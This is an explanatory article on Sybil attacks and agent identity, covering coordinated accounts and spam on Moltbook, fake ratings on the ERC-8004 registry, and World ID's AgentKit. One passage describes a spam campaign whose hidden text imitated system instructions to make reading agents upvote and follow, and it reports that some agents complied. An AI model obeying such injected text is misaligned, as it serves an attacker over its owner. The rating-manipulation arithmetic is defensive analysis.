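Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues found. SlimeZone's post scored 730,708, EnronEnjoyer's 719,000 and MilkMan's 585,886. The researchers' archive contained only 27,269 agents, so each score would have required more than 20 votes from every agent in it. Some votes may have come from the many registered agents that never wrote anything. But an attacker may not have needed extra identities. Another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, and while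 the database was open, anyone could have changed the scores directly. Whatever the cause, the scores don't reliably measure how many independent parties liked a post.

Zhang and colleagues searched the whole site for four signs of shared control: identical text under different names, accounts active at the same times, numbered names, and agents that replied to their own posts. They found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total.

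The largest group of identical posts was an instruction to create units of a token called CLAW. It appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, about 18 times per name. The post was a short piece of code in a fixed format, with fields for the type of token, the action and the token's name, so anyone who wanted the same token would have had a reason to post the same text. Zhang and colleagues treat the posts as one coordinated operation. One person may have controlled all 136 names, but the names may also have belonged to 136 people who had read the same instructions.

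Activity at the same times is stronger evidence when the overlap is high. For each pair of agents, the researchers counted the ten-minute windows in which at least one was active and calculated the share in which both were. The highest-scoring pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of 64 windows (95%). This could still be innocent, because two strangers' agents would overlap almost completely if both woke on the hour every four hours.

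Shared names can mislead in the same way. A series of 141 accounts named "coalition_node_" followed by a number looks like the work of one operator, but Li's search also found a group of 125 with names based on "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently. The remaining sign, an agent replying to itself, appeared in 1,183 agents, but it is not evidence of who controls any other agent.

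Combining signs makes a mistake less likely, but only twenty agents showed three or more. A careful operator could also avoid all four signs by giving agents unrelated names, varying their text and staggering their schedules. The true share of agents under shared control could therefore be higher or lower than 13.7%. Investigators have more evidence where agents pay to register, because they can trace the money, as they have on ERC-8004, an open registry where anyone can register and rate agents.

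### 5,000 posts in a minute

An operator could flood Moltbook with only a few identities. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on 31 January that published 7,179 posts from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Those posts made up about 3% of all posts in its seventeen days of data.

The first campaign repeated a slogan offering "Karma for Karma", and 4,999 copies appeared in one minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts, but this hardly affected the damage because one account did most of the posting. Even a perfect count of Moltbook's users would not have prevented this attack, but a limit of one post per minute would have.

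The second campaign tried to recruit other people's agents. Its posts contained hidden text that imitated system instructions and told any agent reading them to upvote and follow. This technique, called prompt injection, works if an agent mistakes text it is reading for a command from its user. A successful attacker gains votes from agents with independent owners, so checking who owns each agent would not reveal the manipulation.

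10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed. Zhang and colleagues found that, among replies to posts they classed as attacks of various kinds, 4.9% went along with the post and 7.5% warned against it or reported it. At that rate, an attacker would need a large audience to recruit many agents, but would not have to pay for them.

Both campaigns took place before Moltbook introduced a verification test for agents in early February. The test is a reverse CAPTCHA, meant to admit software and keep people out. 10a Labs notes that a person can pass it by hand or with a language model, and then use an ordinary program to post through an agent's account.

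### Registration under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Meta did not disclose the price but called Moltbook's ideas novel, according to Fortune's *Meta acquires Moltbook social network for agents* (2026). Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division, as Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports.

Days later, Moltbook changed its terms. The old terms made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring their agents. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* quotes the new terms as making each user "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. According to Digital Today, the new terms also set a minimum age of 13. Users still needed an X account to sign up. The new clause assigns responsibility for an agent to its user, but it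 does not help a victim identify a user who opened their X account under a false name.

By May 2026, joining Moltbook took more steps than at launch. *SKILL.md*, its instructions for agents, required an owner to confirm an email address and then post a verification message on X. Before a new agent's post became visible, the agent also had to solve an arithmetic problem hidden in scrambled text. In the example, a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five, and the answer is 15.00. The agent had five minutes to reply, and agents that Moltbook trusted could skip the test.

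The puzzle stops a script that cannot read, but one model can solve it for thousands of accounts in turn.

Moltbook's new posting limits do more. In its first 24 hours, an agent may post once every two hours and comment 20 times. After that, it may post once every half hour and comment 50 times a day. Two accounts could no longer publish thousands of posts in a minute, and an operator who replaces a banned agent has to start again under the first-day limits. The waiting period resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe, because it applies to honest newcomers too.

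But Moltbook applies these limits to each API key, so an operator can get around them by registering more agents. EnronEnjoyer and the other three accounts made at least 118,199 comments on 5 February. At 50 comments a day each, it would take 2,364 established agents to match that. If each agent needed its own X account, the phone checks would cost about $236 at the average price for X. The operator would also need as many email addresses, and would have to keep X from noticing the accounts. To limit the total activity of one person's agents, Moltbook would have to recognise the person behind them. World ID and AgentKit aim to make this possible by tying agents to one verified human.

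## ERC-8004, an open registry where anyone can register and rate agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents, puts its records on public blockchains, so anyone can look up which address registered an agent, which addresses rated it, and who first sent those addresses money. Moltbook kept its records in a private database, and outsiders learned how few owners its agents had only because of a security flaw.

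*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard to let agents from different organisations find and hire one another without already trusting each other. For example, an agent that needs a report translated could search for translation agents, compare their ratings and pay one of them. The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and others opened a few days later on two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

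### Three registries

Each registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The identity registry gives every new agent a number and a token. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can sell it or give it away. The token can point to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. The registry also records where to send payments. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so someone who buys the token gets the agent's reputation too.

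The reputation registry stores ratings. A reviewer submits a number and can add two tags to indicate what the number measures, such as uptime or quality. The reviewer can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their ratings but cannot delete them, and anyone can attach a reply.

The contract's only rule against fake ratings is that an agent's owner, and any address the owner has authorised to manage the agent, cannot rate it. But it checks only the address that sends the rating, so an owner can create a second address, send it enough money for the transaction fee and rate the agent from there.

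The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat a job and lose a deposit if it reports a false result, or it might check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the answer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in use on the three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Contributors to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread have proposed extensions to the registry, including one for combining the verdicts of several validators.

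Validation may not remove the Sybil problem. In a pre-launch draft, the agent's owner chooses the validator, so they could choose another address they control. A buyer would then have to work out which validators are independent, as they already do with reviewers.

### Why the standard leaves Sybils to others

The rules on who could rate an agent loosened as the standard developed. In the first draft, clients had to register before they could leave a rating, and the agent had to authorise each client when it accepted a job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, dropped registration for clients but still required the agent's signature, and it limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the contracts that went live, any address except those that control the agent can rate it without the agent's signature, and the rating can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

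The signature would not have stopped Sybils, because an operator can authorise its own fake customers. It would also have let an agent avoid bad ratings by refusing to authorise clients who might complain. The later draft warns that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

ERC-8004 leaves it to whoever uses the ratings to filter them. To get an average from the live contract, a program has to list the reviewers to include. The drafters expected specialist services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and intended the standard itself to make ratings public in a common format.

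They did this because storing data and running calculations on a blockchain costs money, a separate service can use more sophisticated methods than a contract can, and buyers need different levels of protection. Someone ordering a pizza may be happy to rely on ratings, while someone who wants a medical diagnosis may insist on validation.

A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum explained that the standard doesn't require a deposit because deposits offer little security without a way to settle disputes, and because a single compulsory scheme would not suit every kind of agent.

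These are good reasons to keep scoring out of the contract, but scoring services still have the hardest task, which is to find out which addresses belong to the same party. They work from the same addresses as everyone else. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity, and ERC-8004 records only the protocol identity. The services have also been slow to appear. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but they found that the general system for judging reviewers did not yet exist.

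### Registered agents and working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 agents: 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BSC and 50,985 on Base. Only about 12,000 of these agents (7%) had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base.

The number of working agents was probably lower still, because some listed services may not run. ASPERN, a site that monitors agent-run finance, contacted 2,579 agent hosts and got an answer from 683, although its list may include agents from outside ERC-8004.

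On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, compared with 37% on Base. Some owners may have reserved a number for later use, but most of these agents will probably never get a link, because 92% of the Ethereum agents that gained one after registration did so within a day.

Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 agents appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. The ten largest owners held 51.4% of these agents. Liu could retrieve and read the registration files of only 72 of the 2,144 agents that linked to one.

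Someone who registers thousands of agents from one wallet does not necessarily run them. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered 6,975 agents through one address and then transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which may belong to its customers. Counting agents by their first owner would attribute all of these to one party.

Ownership on BSC looks evenly spread, with the top 1% of wallets holding 12.1% of agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. But more than 49,000 agents, nearly all on BSC, have the same description as AI trading agents for several blockchains. The registry records don't show whether these agents belong to thousands of customers who used one template or to a few operators with thousands of wallets.

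The total has grown a great deal since May. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 identities by October, over three times the May total, though its figure covers blockchain-based markets in general. ASPERN's live dashboard shows 941,317 for ERC-8004 alone, of which 22% have a readable registration file. The two sources may cover different dates and blockchains.

Little of the growth seems to have come from Ethereum in the first weeks after the study. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, the forum user OB-David counted about 34,000 agents there on 9 June, about 1,700 more than Xiong and colleagues had found four weeks earlier.

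ASPERN also lists 703,467 distinct owners, or about 1.3 agents each. That spread would be remarkably even for people, and if the owners are instead addresses, the count is a poor guide to the number of parties behind them.

### Ratings without customers

By mid-May, the three registries held about 155,000 ratings, 79% of them on Base. Only about 5% of agents on Ethereum and BSC had any ratings, compared with 56% on Base.

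Xiong and colleagues checked each rating for evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. They counted a rating as having evidence if its attached file named a payment or a task. By this measure, 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BSC had no evidence.

A real customer might not have attached proof, so the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Many agents there accept payment through x402, a protocol that lets software include payment in a web request. These payments use USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, and leave a recognisable record. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

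The second test accepts a payment to any recipient, not just the agent under review. Failing it doesn't prove that a rating is fake, because the reviewer may have paid by other means, used a free service, or had no need to buy anything, like a monitoring service that checks whether agents are online.

Reviewers also rated many agents that had nothing to review. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. Reviewers could have found a few of these agents by other routes, but they are unlikely to have found all 11,800 that way. It is more likely that a program went through the list of agent numbers and rated them.

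The same agent's ratings also differ between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents that said they were on both BSC and Base and had ratings on each. The two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), partly because nearly all the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, a buyer who relied on the BSC scores would have seen almost no difference between agents whose scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

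### Moving an average

Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 80, and buyers consider only agents that score at least 90. If ratings have no upper limit, the owner needs one fake rating of 130, because (4 × 80 + 130) ÷ 5 = 90. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

The live contract's limit of 10³⁸ is far too high to prevent this. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

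A rating of 130 may not look strange, because reviewers use the same field for different quantities. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 had the tag "revenues", and some values were close to 5,000. Ratings with the same tag can also use different scales. Under "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers seem to have given marks out of 5 and others out of 100, so an agent with one top mark on each scale would average 52.5.

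Now suppose that no rating can exceed 100. The owner needs four fake ratings of 100, because (4 × 80 + 4 × 100) ÷ 8 = 90. The general formula is

k = n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 40 ratings averaging 80 would need 40 fake ones, so a long record gives some protection. But few agents have one. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, a single extra 100 was enough to bring the median agent on each blockchain to 90.

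The owner doesn't need four addresses, because the contract lets one address rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. In Liu's data on the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, one address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings. An attacker needs Sybils only if the program that reads the ratings limits how much each address counts.

Fake ratings are cheap in either case. The median transaction fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The four ratings in the example would cost 22 cents on Ethereum and about one cent on Base, plus a little more to set up new addresses. The cheapest phone verification in the Cambridge data cost 8 cents, enough for about 30 ratings on Base.

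Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the payments agents receive. On Base, the median was $0.70 per agent, or 259 times that cost. The median covers only agents to which they could trace at least one payment, and most registered agents had none. It also leaves out payments through shared wallets and escrow accounts, so it understates what some agents earned.

An attacker would compare the cost of the ratings with the extra income they bring in, which is only part of what an agent earns. For an agent that earns $0.70, a 1% increase would be worth 0.7 cents, enough to pay for two ratings on Base. An agent without customers gains nothing until someone relies on its score. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

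Someone can use the same method to damage a competitor, even if ratings have to be between 0 and 100. It would take 171 ratings of zero, costing 46 cents at the Base price, to lower the average of the agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to just under 90.

The competitor could escape the bad ratings by registering again, but would lose the good ones too. A dishonest agent has fewer good ratings to lose, so this tactic, known as whitewashing, costs it little more than another transaction fee.

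### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new address normally has to receive some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay a transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced which address first funded each reviewer. If address A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, they put B and C in the same group. They also combined groups from different blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one blockchain.

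They treated reviewers with a shared funder as Sybils. Then they removed those reviewers' ratings to see which agents still had any.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents | Agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

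BSC had only 76 reviewers, of whom 45 were flagged, so reclassifying four of them would change the percentage flagged by about five percentage points. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings there. If their common funder turned out to be innocent, the percentage of BSC ratings flagged would fall from 96.3% to about 22%. The percentage of agents left without ratings would change much less, because this group rated only 312 agents.

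A common funder may be an exchange or a platform rather than an attacker. Many people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new address, so two strangers who use the same exchange can have the same first funder. A platform that gives each new customer a small amount to cover fees would also give unrelated customers a common funder.

Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, treating them as infrastructure, but this does not exclude an exchange that pays out from an ordinary address. The paper and its appendices describe no step for identifying exchanges, and they do not estimate how many flagged reviewers were independent.

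The appendices examine how some groups behaved, with one example from each blockchain. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings for three agents, and 89% were perfect scores. This pattern would be unlikely if the reviewers were unrelated customers of the same exchange.

Each reviewer in the large BSC group gave about eight ratings to every agent it reviewed. Nearly three-quarters of the group's scores were exactly 70, and it produced 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours. A shared program almost certainly wrote these ratings. Its purpose is less clear, because 70 is an odd score to choose for promoting an agent.

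In the clearest example, from Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The funding test ignores smart contracts, so on its own it would miss these Sybil wallets. It can also flag innocent reviewers.

On Base, 669 ratings cite a code that matches a real x402 payment. For all but one, the money went to an escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a client's payment until an agent finishes the job. The funding test flagged 713 of the 770 Base ratings that declared any proof of payment, so it must have flagged at least 612 of the 669 with a matching payment.

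One explanation is that operators hired their own agents to make the ratings look genuine. Another is that the test flagged real customers whose wallets had a common funder. All jobs use the same escrow account, so the researchers could not tell from the payment which agent received the money.

The flagged ratings affected scores differently on different blockchains, which suggests different motives. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents that listed a service and so had something to sell. On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference.

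Promotion is therefore a good explanation for many of the flagged ratings on Ethereum. On Base, many ratings have tags about risk, and some may come from services that score every agent automatically. If one company does this from 50 wallets, a buyer should count it as one reviewer, but the company isn't necessarily being dishonest. The evidence that many reviewers acted together is stronger than the evidence that they meant to deceive anyone.

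### Limits for each responsible party

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes for the next version. They proposed a standard test to separate working agents from placeholders, which search tools would then hide. Each tag would also have a fixed unit and range, and the contract would reject values outside that range. Some projects have already made similar changes to their own copies of the contracts or their own tools. Nuwa's version of the contracts, for example, limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

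They also recommend replacing the average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values. A median protects an agent with hundreds of ratings from one extreme value, and it can do the same for an agent with only four. If those four ratings are 70, 80, 80 and 90, an added rating of 130 leaves the median at 80. But if four Sybils each rated the agent 100 instead, the median would rise to 95, while the average would rise from 80 to only 90.

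Another recommendation is to require proof of a payment or task with every rating. This would stop reviewers from rating agents they had never used, but an operator can pay its own agent and get most of the money back. If a marketplace takes a 5% fee, a fake job for 10 cents costs the operator half a cent. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to ratings backed by larger payments, or requiring a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute. At the same 5% fee, a fake rating backed by $100 would cost the operator $5.

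The most important recommendation from Xiong and colleagues is to limit the influence of each responsible party instead of each address. Suppose 20 honest customers each rate an agent 60, and its owner rates it 100 from each of 1,000 addresses. The average is 99.2 if each address counts once, but 61.9 if each party counts once. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address that shares a funding source with the owner, which would lower the average to 60.

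This works only if the registry can identify which addresses belong to the same party. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping addresses by their funding or by an identity that someone else has verified.

Funding is easy to check but also easy to disguise. If the owner in the example funded the 1,000 addresses from ten unconnected sources, the registry would count them as ten parties and the average would be 73.3. Honest customers could also lose influence. If all 20 had withdrawn money from the same exchange, the registry would treat them as one party. Their single rating of 60 and the owner's single rating of 100 would then average 80, even if the owner had not disguised the funding.

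A verified identity avoids both problems if the verification is sound, but it needs an issuer that others trust, as Douceur argued. It could also reveal whom people do business with, since every rating is public and permanent. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes adding private credentials on top of ERC-8004. An agent could use one to prove, for example, that a person is behind it, without adding to the public record of who deals with whom.

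*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a companion standard that is already final, sets out checks on an agent's tokens, media content, contract code, web application and wallet. These could help a buyer avoid an unsafe agent, but they don't cover the people who rate it, so an owner whose agent passed all five could still praise it from a thousand addresses.

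## World ID and AgentKit, which tie agents to one verified human

A personhood credential lets its holder show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The issuer may give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must appear at each service under a separate pseudonym, so that nobody can connect their activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

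A forum that allows one account per credential can count its members without knowing their names. It also prevents whitewashing, because someone it bans can't come back with a new account. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier would have worked much the same way.

Researchers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues argued that AI had made them urgent, and relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could not turn up in person or break strong cryptography. They did not back a particular design. One option would be for a state to issue a credential to everyone with a tax number, with no way to trace its use afterwards. Estonia's national ID card also uses cryptography, but it does not hide which cardholder is acting.

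World ID, which was already running when the paper appeared, verifies people by their irises instead of their tax numbers. It belongs to World (formerly Worldcoin), a network that OpenAI head Sam Altman founded with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. By March 2026, World claimed nearly 18 million verified people, and that month it began letting them vouch for AI agents.

### From an iris to a nullifier

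A person enrols by looking into an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes. Worldcoin's *Iris Recognition Inference System* describes the software that finds the iris in the images and turns its texture into a string of bits called an iris code. Two codes from the same eye differ in relatively few bits, while codes from different eyes differ in about half. World compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled and accepts the person if none is too similar.

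The person's phone holds a secret random number. World adds a hash of this secret to a public list, according to the *User Terms And Conditions* of Tools for Humanity, the company that builds World's tools. When the person uses World ID, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret behind one of the hashes on the list. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, so the website can check it without learning which hash it refers to.

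This would not be enough for a poll, because one person could vote a thousand times and look like a thousand anonymous members of the list. The phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a code that exposes repeated use in one setting without naming the holder. In simplified form,

nullifier = H(secret, application, action),

where H is a hash function. Someone who votes on Monday and tries again on Tuesday produces the same nullifier, so the poll rejects the second vote. In a different poll, the same person produces an unrelated code. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the nullifier comes from a secret on the list, so a voter can't simply invent a new one. World's earlier documentation, under the name Worldcoin, states that nobody can link one person's nullifiers across applications.

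World changed this system in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that until then, a credential was tied to the device its owner had used at enrolment. People now have an account that works on several devices, and they can replace its keys or recover it after losing a phone. Nullifiers are also now single-use, which makes it harder to track a person from one verification to the next. A service that allows five requests per person could still enforce its limit by defining five numbered actions and accepting each person's nullifier for each action only once.

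### Telling 18 million people apart

World's white paper, in a copy hosted by WorldDAO, describes two kinds of iris-matching error. In a false match, the system wrongly identifies a newcomer as someone already enrolled and turns them away. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone already enrolled, who can then get a second World ID.

False matches become more common as the database grows. Let p be the chance that a comparison between two different people produces a false match, and M the number of people enrolled. The system compares each newcomer with all M people, so it should expect

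pM

false matches per newcomer. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is close to pM as long as pM is small.

| False-match rate p | Expected false matches with 18 million enrolled | Expected false matches with 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 billion | 0.00009 | 0.005 |

An error rate of one in a thousand is good for face recognition, but it would make a search for duplicates useless. Even at one in a million, nearly every newcomer would be mistaken for someone already enrolled.

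Iris recognition can produce far fewer false matches. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared every pair of 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East, covering people of 152 nationalities. With reasonable thresholds, the false-match rate across the roughly 200 billion comparisons was below 1 in 200 billion.

At that rate, World would wrongly turn away about one newcomer in 11,000 with 18 million people enrolled, and one in 200 with a billion. As enrollment grew from zero to a billion, the expected number of false matches would be pM²/2, or 2.5 million, where p is the false-match rate and M is the final number of people enrolled. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Daugman tested his own algorithm and World uses different cameras and software.

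The operator can also tighten the threshold as the database grows. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a page on the University of Cambridge's website, points out that false matches become rare very quickly as the system requires closer agreement between iris codes. If the database grew from 18 million people to a billion, p would have to fall by a factor of about 56 to keep the system from turning away a larger share of newcomers. That takes only a small change in the threshold.

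But a stricter threshold also makes the system more likely to miss people who return. If it misses 1% of them, someone with one World ID would need about 100 attempts to get a second. To get a third, they would have to avoid matching both earlier codes, which has only a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt if the errors are independent. An attacker might instead try to fool the Orb with an artificial eye, and the defence against this is the Orb's ability to detect fakes. Repeatedly scanning one real eye is a poor way to get thousands of identities, and persuading thousands of other people to lend their World IDs is more promising.

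### How a person authorises agents

World released AgentKit in beta on 17 March 2026. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World Foundation engineer says Moltbook influenced the design because some people there had posed as bots and others had run large networks of bots.

The owner gives AgentKit the address of the agent's cryptocurrency wallet, scans a QR code with World's app and approves the request. A smart contract called AgentBook then links the wallet to a "humanId", an anonymous code for the owner. The owner can register more agents, which all share the same humanId.

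Exa, a search service for AI agents, shows how a website uses this. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks for search results, and Exa replies that payment is required. The reply includes a challenge with Exa's web address, the time and a random number.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's private key and sends the request again.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find the humanId.
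4. If the person behind the agent has free requests left, Exa returns the results. Otherwise, the agent can pay through x402.

The random number and the time prevent anyone from reusing an old signature. *Human-Verified Agent Email* (Pico, 2026) includes code for the email service AgentLair that rejects repeated random numbers and signatures older than five minutes.

Exa learns the wallet's address and the humanId, but not the owner's name or iris code. The owner provides a zero-knowledge proof only at registration. After that, the agent only has to sign messages, so it can work while its owner is asleep.

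Exa gives each person 100 free searches a month and another 100 requests for the contents of web pages. AgentLair gives each person three free emails. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, offers no free allowance. According to its *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, an agent that pays gets a standard browser, while one that also proves it has a human behind it gets a browser that anti-bot companies recognise.

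### Five free requests and 1,000 agents

Suppose a website gives away five requests and charges one cent for each one after that. An operator has 1,000 agents, each with its own wallet, and each agent makes five requests. If the website gives five free requests to each wallet, all 5,000 requests are free. If it gives five to each person, the operator pays $49.95 for the other 4,995.

What matters is how many people own the agents:

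| Owners of the 1,000 agents | Free requests with a limit per agent | Free requests with a limit per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 5,000 | 5 |
| 200 people with five agents each | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people with one agent each | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The allowance stays the same whether an owner splits a task among fifty copies of a model or gives it all to one, so nobody has to decide what counts as one agent.

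The operator in this example can still make all 5,000 requests by paying for them. That is fine for web searches, which the website can supply in any quantity, but not for concert tickets. The World Foundation engineer argues that agents with money could buy up everything scarce, and that only a limit per person prevents this. If the concert hall in the earlier example counted people instead of accounts, the reseller could buy two tickets instead of 1,000.

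World demonstrated this with 500 hats, available only to people with a World ID. Agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained reports that each person could get only one hat, no matter how many agents they created.

The website also has to count correctly when many requests arrive at once. AgentLair's published code reads how many free emails a person has used, sends the new one, then updates the count. If 1,000 agents with the same owner each send an email at the same moment, the code could read a count of zero for many of them and send their emails for free. Moltbook's voting system had a similar weakness. A service can avoid this by checking and updating the count in a single step before it fulfills the request.

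### What the humanId reveals

The humanId appears to be the same for every application, unlike an ordinary World ID nullifier, which is different for each one. In Pico's code, AgentLair looks up the humanId using only the wallet's address and blockchain, so the result can't depend on which website makes the request. Exa and AgentLair would see the same humanId for the same person, even if that person used a different agent for each. AgentBook is also on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up wallets and group those that share a humanId.

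AgentKit therefore seems to fall short of the second requirement that Adler and colleagues set. A person might use one agent to buy medicine, another to post political comments and a third to order a hat. The hat shop needs a delivery address, which it could match to the humanId. It could then find the other two wallets in AgentBook and look up what they have paid for, because x402 payments in USDC are also public. A separate nullifier for each website would prevent this, but the owner's phone would probably have to produce a new proof whenever an agent visited a new site.

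With a shared identifier, websites could warn one another about a humanId with a record of abuse, and its owner could not escape that record by registering new agents. But one badly behaved agent could then get its owner shut out of many services at once.

Owners also need a way to withdraw their approval. Exa, Browserbase and Pico explain how to register a wallet but not how to remove one. A thief who copies an agent's private key can keep signing new messages, so the five-minute limit on signatures is little help. As long as the wallet stays in AgentBook, the thief could use up the owner's free requests or get the humanId banned.

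### How much people use it

World said in April 2026 that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, or about 25 times per verified person. This figure includes uses by people with no agent. There is much less evidence of AgentKit's use, consisting of 500 hats claimed by buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain, and a few services that accept AgentKit. Anyone could count the wallets registered in AgentBook, but as with ERC-8004, that count would not show how many agents are working.

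World has since made AgentKit available to people who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks that include agent verification (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Okta, which sells login systems to companies, is planning a product called Human Principal that would let websites check whether a person is behind an agent, with World ID as one of several methods. AgentKit will be of little use to most websites until more of their customers have a World ID, and World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026).

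### Biometric data and the right to delete it

People can't replace their irises as they can a stolen password. World says its system keeps no personal data that its contributors or anyone else can access, but it has to keep something to compare newcomers with. It has moved its iris codes to secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a fragment of the data and compare codes without any of them seeing a complete one. This reduces the damage if someone breaks into one computer, though people still have to trust the organisations running the computers not to combine their fragments.

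Letting people delete their iris codes makes it harder to limit each person to one World ID. If World deletes someone's iris code, their next scan will find no match and they can enrol again. World would need to cancel their old World ID at the same time, but if the public list is truly anonymous, it doesn't know which entry is theirs. World could ask them to identify the entry from their phone before it deletes the code, but this works only if they still have the credential and are willing to give it up.

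World also argues, according to Biometric Update, that proof of personhood protects privacy because websites that can verify that visitors are human have less need to monitor them. Adler and colleagues similarly worry that, without proof of personhood, websites overwhelmed by AI will demand legal identification from everyone. This is plausible, but a website that adopts World ID can still monitor its visitors.

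### People who cannot reach an Orb

According to Briefly's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity*, there were nearly 1,000 Orbs in early 2026, or one for every 18,000 people enrolled. To reach a billion people with 1,000 Orbs, each Orb would have to scan a million people, which would take more than nine years of continuous use at five minutes per person. World would need many more Orbs, in places where people without an agent or a smartphone have little reason to visit one.

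AgentKit's beta required an Orb scan, but the World Foundation engineer says later versions will also accept passports with a chip. Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* already ties agents to passports, using a zero-knowledge proof to keep the holder's details private. Accepting passports would help people who live far from an Orb, but many people don't have a passport, and some dual nationals have two.

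World ID also has a level of verification that requires only a selfie. This is convenient but can't reliably detect people who enrol twice. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a selfie is fair evidence that the person holding a phone is its owner, but a search among 18 million faces would return about 18,000 false matches. A website that accepts selfies to let more people in therefore loses much of its protection against duplicate enrolment.

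How much exclusion matters depends on what the website offers. Someone without a World ID can still pay to use Exa, but couldn't get one of the hats at any price.

### One issuer or several

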